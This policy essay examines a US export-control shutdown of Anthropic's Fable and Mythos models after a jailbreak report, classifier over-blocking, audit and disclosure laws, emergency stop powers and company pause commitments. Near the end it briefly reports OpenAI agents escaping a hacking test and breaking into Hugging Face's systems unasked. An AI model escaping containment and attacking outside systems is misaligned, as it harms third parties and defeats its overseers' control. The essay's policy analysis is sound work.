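The June letter imposed a crude downstream-use condition, under which Anthropic's right to offer a model depended on each user's nationality and not on what the user was doing. It would have cut off a Canadian working to protect a hospital's computers but could have left an American criminal with access.

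Even this simple condition was hard to meet. American export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign, so a foreign passport would not have proved that a user counted as foreign. An email address or a payment card is even weaker evidence. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic may know only that company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises business customers, as well as developers, to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

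During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer presumes Anthropic did this to comply with the order. A company that checks nationality has to hold more personal information about all its users, most of whom have done nothing suspicious.

To limit what people do with a model, a developer has to watch how they use it. Anthropic had already required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It said the requirement had real drawbacks with customers.

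Anthropic also relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable users whose requests are blocked get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8.

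Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

Dangerous requests blocked: 99% of 100 = 99

Harmless requests blocked: 1% of 999,900 ≈ 9,999

Only about one blocked request in 100 would be dangerous. If an authority punishes a developer for every dangerous answer but not for unnecessary refusals, the developer will block much more than it needs to.

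Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began writing a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily people could find the technique. If Anthropic's test results were right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion.

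A severity scale would let an authority punish serious failures without demanding perfection. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, points out that nobody can yet build a model that is impossible to jailbreak, so requiring one might rule out useful frontier models altogether. He also worries that these conditions turn companies into gatekeepers who must judge their customers' intentions while trying to sell to them. Some customers will lie, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that criminals can get technology to China and Russia even when exporters check their buyers.

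When an authority licenses a training run, the model has no customers to inspect yet, but the authority can ask whether the developer has the tools to control access later. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality or employer before June, it could have obeyed the letter without cutting off Americans. Preparing those tools would cost a developer money and reduce customers' privacy, but it would let the government restrict a model without shutting it down.

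### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to control the spread of advanced AI through a published rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued that January, limited exports of advanced chips and of the weights of models above an adjustable compute threshold. Companies based in approved countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines.

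A chip buyer in one of these countries had to sign a certificate before using the rule's main exemption. By signing, the buyer promised not to pass the chips without permission to companies based elsewhere, or to rent them out so such companies could train a controlled model. If the quantity of chips was large enough, the seller sent the certificate to the department.

If a company based outside the approved countries wanted help to train a controlled model, an American cloud company was also supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer to get one. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips, and it still applied after someone fine-tuned those weights.

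This came closer to regulating training than the June letter. A foreign developer without permission might never get the chips for a large run, whereas Anthropic could have kept training throughout the shutdown. The rule's security condition also covered theft, which the letter barely did. But the provisions on weights controlled who could hold a copy of a model, not who could query it, so they would have done little about foreign users of Fable.

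The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The rule had created a category for model weights on the official list of controlled technologies. Without that category, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department probably could not use the list to control Fable and Mythos in 2026.

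### How far existing powers stretch

The department instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters can take effect immediately. Kessler said they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The letter cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the controls covered foreigners from every country. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

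It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it.

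The government could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak. With much effort, engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

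Loveless gives a simpler defence in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model, with both civilian and military uses, is the kind of product they exist to govern. This argument is more convincing for a model's weights than for its answers, because a foreign employee who handles the weights probably does receive controlled technology.

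Officials could try to use the same power against a training run. If the department required a licence before foreign researchers could handle an unfinished model, a developer might have to take many of its engineers off the project. But a run in an American data centre with an entirely American staff and no foreign users involves no export. Export law can slow such a run only indirectly, so it is a poor substitute for training approval.

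The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, could apply to training more directly. Biden used its information-gathering power to make developers report large training runs. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, a president could in theory go further by giving scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or by ordering other companies to prioritize different work.

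The memo considers this unlikely. No president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone making them. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, for six years, so any use today would depend on a further renewal. Another section protects companies from antitrust lawsuits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use this protection to agree to pause large training runs.

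The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also gives the president emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. The Treasury already uses these powers to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But an amendment to the act protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. Officials would also need to connect the model to a foreign threat, which would be difficult if the danger came from an American developer's own training run.

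According to the memo, the government cannot build a complete system for licensing AI out of existing powers. The June case is consistent with this, because the department stopped two models but had no published standard or procedure for judging the next one.

### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have decided whether the June controls were legal. Anthropic did not challenge them. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers and had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may find that there is no longer a dispute to settle.

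Anthropic did go to court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to make military contractors stop using Claude.

In August, Judge Rita Lin found one of these designations unlawful and wrote that the government could not use an empty appeal to national security to punish its critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court held that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern about Claude's reliability, not proof of bad intentions, and that courts should read an ambiguous law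 in the government's favour when national security is at stake (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The case concerns military purchasing, so it doesn't settle what counts as an export. But it suggests that some judges would hesitate to overrule officials who said a model was dangerous.

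These cases also help explain why Anthropic chose to negotiate in June. It had to wait more than five months for its first final ruling against the Pentagon, whereas negotiation ended the export controls in 18 days. A developer that loses sales every day gains little from winning in court half a year later. The government can therefore get its way with a legally doubtful order if the order takes effect immediately.

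### The case for acting quickly

Supporters of the controls can point out that Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was built on the same model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. When officials learned that someone had got around a safeguard, they could not immediately know how much further an attacker might go.

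An export control letter let officials act three days after the model's release, whereas a single review under Romney's bill could have taken 90 days. Anthropic had not published the weights, so it could withdraw the model completely. The pressure also led to a new safeguard, although Anthropic maintained that the old ones had blocked everything dangerous.

Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call from Amazon. The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

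However, the shutdown also took Mythos away from people, including some in allied countries, who were using it to find and repair security flaws. If rival models could do what Amazon had made Fable do, an attacker could switch to one of them. Officials haven't published their evaluation, so nobody outside the government can judge whether the emergency justified the shutdown.

### Critics from left and right

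The Center for American Progress says the president now decides who can have a powerful model early and when the public can use it. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving the Republican Party a new model before an election while withholding it from the Democrats. Judge Lin's finding that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions makes the broader fear of favouritism more credible.

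The secrecy troubled members of both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

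Dean Ball, who had attacked the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for creating a federal veto, saw the controls as the start of a new era in AI governance. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry but no FDA, where officials boast that they don't license medicines until a drug company warns them about one of its own products. The comparison fits an administration that disclaimed licensing on 2 June and demanded a licence on 12 June. According to a profile by River Page in The Free Press, Ball had advised the White House in 2025 and announced in mid-June that he was joining OpenAI, so he knew the administration well but was about to work for Anthropic's main rival.

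Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his complaint as the lack of a coherent law setting out when, and by what standard, the government should treat frontier AI as a national security matter. He does not dispute that it has the power to do so. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, and would prefer to regulate it at home.

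Anthropic objected to the method but accepted the principle that the government could block a model. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have this power if outside assessors found a model's risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. It regards the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such a law.

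Under such a law, officials could still stop a model the same day. They would then have to give the developer their evidence, apply the same test to rival models and defend the order before a judge within a few days. If Anthropic was right that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, officials would have had to explain why they restricted Fable but not Haiku.

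## Laws that require audits and disclosure instead of permission

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois let AI developers train models without permission but require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act would create similar duties nationwide in the United States and add a power to stop a model in an emergency.

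### Why some people prefer disclosure

Officials must decide what a safe training run looks like before they can run a permit system, and nobody yet knows. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, says the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law (Fathom, 2026). He would rather license competing private verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose judgement proves unreliable. Meanwhile, officials would learn from what developers disclose.

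Mistakes also do less harm under these laws. Asking for the wrong document wastes some of the developer's time, whereas refusing a harmless run means nobody gets the model. Disclosure is politically easier too. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

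Under a disclosure law, a developer can honestly disclose a poor safety plan and still carry on training. Whether disclosure protects anyone depends on what officials, customers or investors can do about a bad report.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball and Yale's Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should apply to large AI companies instead of particular models. Ball also criticised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

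Their main complaint is about compute thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Training computation is also getting harder to count. Large runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a failure forces it to repeat 3 × 10^25 FLOP of work:

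Total with the lost work: 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The run crosses the threshold only if the lost work counts. Lawmakers would have to settle many questions like this, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how the law should treat a small model whose design came from a large regulated one.

They would prefer a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. In the United States this would cover roughly five to ten firms. Regulators could then look at everything a firm does, including how it protects secret training methods and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Regulators would already be supervising the firm when a dangerous ability appeared during training.

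A spending trigger would miss a newcomer that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. It also leaves open whether firms should need permission, because Congress could require the same large firms to hold a licence, as Jayapal's charter plan would. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be.

### The duties that California nearly imposed before training

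California's Senate Bill 1047 would have regulated developers before a training run began. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost test because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over the compute threshold.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and make senior staff responsible for that protocol. The developer would have judged for itself whether it was ready, without needing the state's consent, but the attorney general could have sued if its failures led to serious harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

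Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year, which required disclosure instead of the first bill's duties before training.

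### What the current laws require

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

Suppose the 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP run from earlier takes 90 days at a steady pace:

Day on which it crosses the threshold: 90 × (1 / 4.5) = 20

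The developer's two weeks start before day 20, because it knew from its plans that the run would cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about the run before training starts.

The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's list of enforcement powers does not include ordering a developer to stop training. The Act also generally exempts research before a model reaches the European market, so a developer that trains a model purely for its own use may have no duties under the Act.

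California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

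New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (June 2026) reports that Illinois legislators have also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315. It goes beyond the other two laws by requiring an outside audit every year.

The table compares the European, California and New York laws with the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

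| Law or bill | Training computation | Size of company | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Any | Duties began 2 August 2025; enforcement began 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
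| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties for larger companies | Introduced 23 July 2026 | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with the kind of company test that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a report when releasing the model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The strictest duties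 would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Because the framework and audit requirements apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a developer funded by investors could spend $10 billion on a secret model, earn almost nothing, and avoid them. Anthropic's June proposals would close this gap by covering developers of very large models with either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to Baker Botts.

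The thresholds could also become outdated. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Under one clause of the bill, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement because the planned run is dangerous. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the run itself. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

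The safety framework, which matters more, would have to describe how the developer protects its weights and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would not have to cover how the developer decides whether to start or continue a training run, although the Under Secretary might add that requirement when writing the detailed rules.

The bill would create two kinds of audit. Each year, an outside firm would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The second audit addresses a weakness of the first, which a developer could pass with an inadequate framework. But the verifier would have to weigh benefits such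 as medical progress against a small chance of mass death, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on the plan, and the government would receive both. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended changes, although later regulations could require some of them. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

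### What an auditor needs to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how much access different audits would need. Many of them work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but it is the most detailed available. They want auditors to cover misuse by customers, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

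The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. An auditor at this level might test a model thoroughly without finding out that the company's engineers were using a more dangerous one.

At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Depending on the audit's purpose, the auditor could get access to the inside of the model, the training process, records of chip use and safety decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor could then compare the chip records with the company's list of training runs, or ask an engineer whether managers had ignored a warning.

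At AAL-3 the auditor would assume even less, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the result. Neither level is possible yet. Today's best audits still depend partly on the developer's honesty, which seriously limits their use as a substitute for permission.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after a major release or accident, and automatic monitoring in between. A yearly audit alone would be too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no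 longer held.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets or give spies another way in. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it or answer the auditor's questions about it. The auditor would have to trust that system, so someone would need to check that the company had not set it up to leave things out.

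The FRONTIER Act uses similar protections. During the yearly audit, a developer could bar the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and require all reading to happen on its premises. Restrictions on licensed verifiers would have to be narrower, and verifiers would have to disclose any important limits on their access in their reports. The public would get a version of these reports with secrets removed. If the public version of a verifier's report seemed to hide too much, federal or state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

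### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still write a dishonest report to keep a client. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. In that group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

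Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than the auditor's character.

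The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, which is modest compared with the normal differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest reports could reduce pollution because the regulator had the power to punish factories, including by closing them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a safety plan is adequate. This probably makes it easier for an AI auditor to bias a report in the client's favour.

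Anthropic's draft federal bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audit and also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

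That rule prevents an obvious bribe but leaves out repeat business. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year whatever the report says. If a critical report lowers the evaluator's chance of getting next year's contract from 90% to 50%, the evaluator can expect to lose:

(0.9 − 0.5) × $5 million = $2 million

This pressure would be stronger in AI than in Gujarat because there are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator that loses one as a client may struggle to replace it.

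The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer would still choose the verifier. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be their main incentive to assess models carefully.

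Congress could copy the Gujarat system more closely by collecting a fee from each developer and letting the Commerce Department assign the evaluators. Developers would object to showing their secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, and evaluators would need time to learn how a new company worked. Congress could let developers reject evaluators with a real conflict of interest, and could make assignments last two or three years. Brundage and colleagues say researchers should urgently explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Anthropic has separately promised to give METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

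### Two ways to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both include a last resort for when disclosure and audits reveal an immediate danger. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power covers development as well as release, so the Secretary could halt a training run. The June export controls could not do this directly.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. In a real emergency, the Secretary could issue it without warning. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, and the provisional order would lapse on day 45. To keep the model shut down, the Secretary would have to issue a final order within those five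 days, with written reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of danger.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it supported the order. But a court generally couldn't review the order until it became final, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A shutdown as short as the 18-day one that Anthropic experienced in June could therefore end before a judge looked at it.

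By default, an order would also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its answers. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

Officials could use the power only if they showed a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They could rarely show this before a training run started. The power is more useful for a run that is already producing alarming test results, or for a finished model that has escaped its developer's control.

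Anthropic's draft uses the same figures, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Press reports describe the power in Anthropic's draft as applying to a model's release and use, so it is less clear that a judge could stop a training run.

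Requiring officials to go to a judge first would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them for their opinions, which Anthropic has good reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. But officials would need time to gather enough evidence to persuade the judge, and the model would still be running. The FRONTIER Act's order is better suited to an escaping model, because a few hours could matter. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by letting a judge review a provisional order within days instead of making the developer wait for a final order.

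Both proposals would stop other parts of the government from acting on the same grounds. The FRONTIER Act's ban explicitly applies to the president, so it might have prevented the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos. Officials could still try to use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army.

### The response to both bills

Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft was based on the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. When the framework came out, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", and the company proposed fines linked to a developer's worldwide revenue, according to Quartz (2026).

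Some safety advocates were furious, saying the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and by 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers.

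In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also criticised the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would override state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

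Illinois could lose its audits before the federal ones began. The bill does not delay its override of state laws, but developers would have up to a year before their first federal audit, and possibly longer before a licensed verifier examined them. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started.

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI bill might be ready for a full House vote in December. Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a rival bill in the Senate. Sources quoted by Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the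 Hill* thought the Senate bill was the only one with a chance before 2027.

The election has since given Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, more room to change the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a state could keep stricter audits. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the start of December.

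## Company rules for stopping and restarting training

Some AI developers have written their own rules for when to stop training a model. These rules resemble an approval requirement without an outside authority, because the company sets the conditions, judges whether it has met them and decides when work can resume. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice in the second half of that year.

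Such rules are often called if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay development or release until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure consumers could not easily get such help from it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and 16 companies had said they would write similar commitments.

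### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

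The promise covered both training and release, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

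Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
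- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then hold back until its own protections are at least as good.

If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless or secretive. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build a highly capable model. One rival publishes convincing evidence of its safety, and the other publishes nothing. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and the second rival's silence leaves it without strong evidence about every competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix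 on competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's safety measures are good enough for it to continue. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. Every three to six months the company must publish a report on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside reviewers must examine that report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic in public but can't stop a training run.

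Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was firmer. A reader replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI blogger thezvi, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

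That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic still has to explain its decisions and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. But a developer is most likely to want to rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the public most needs it kept. Anthropic seems to recognise this. It writes in the new policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate, which would be close to an approval requirement.

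### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. No customer had asked for the attack. OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The models were therefore more dangerous inside the company than when customers used them.

### OpenAI's August pause

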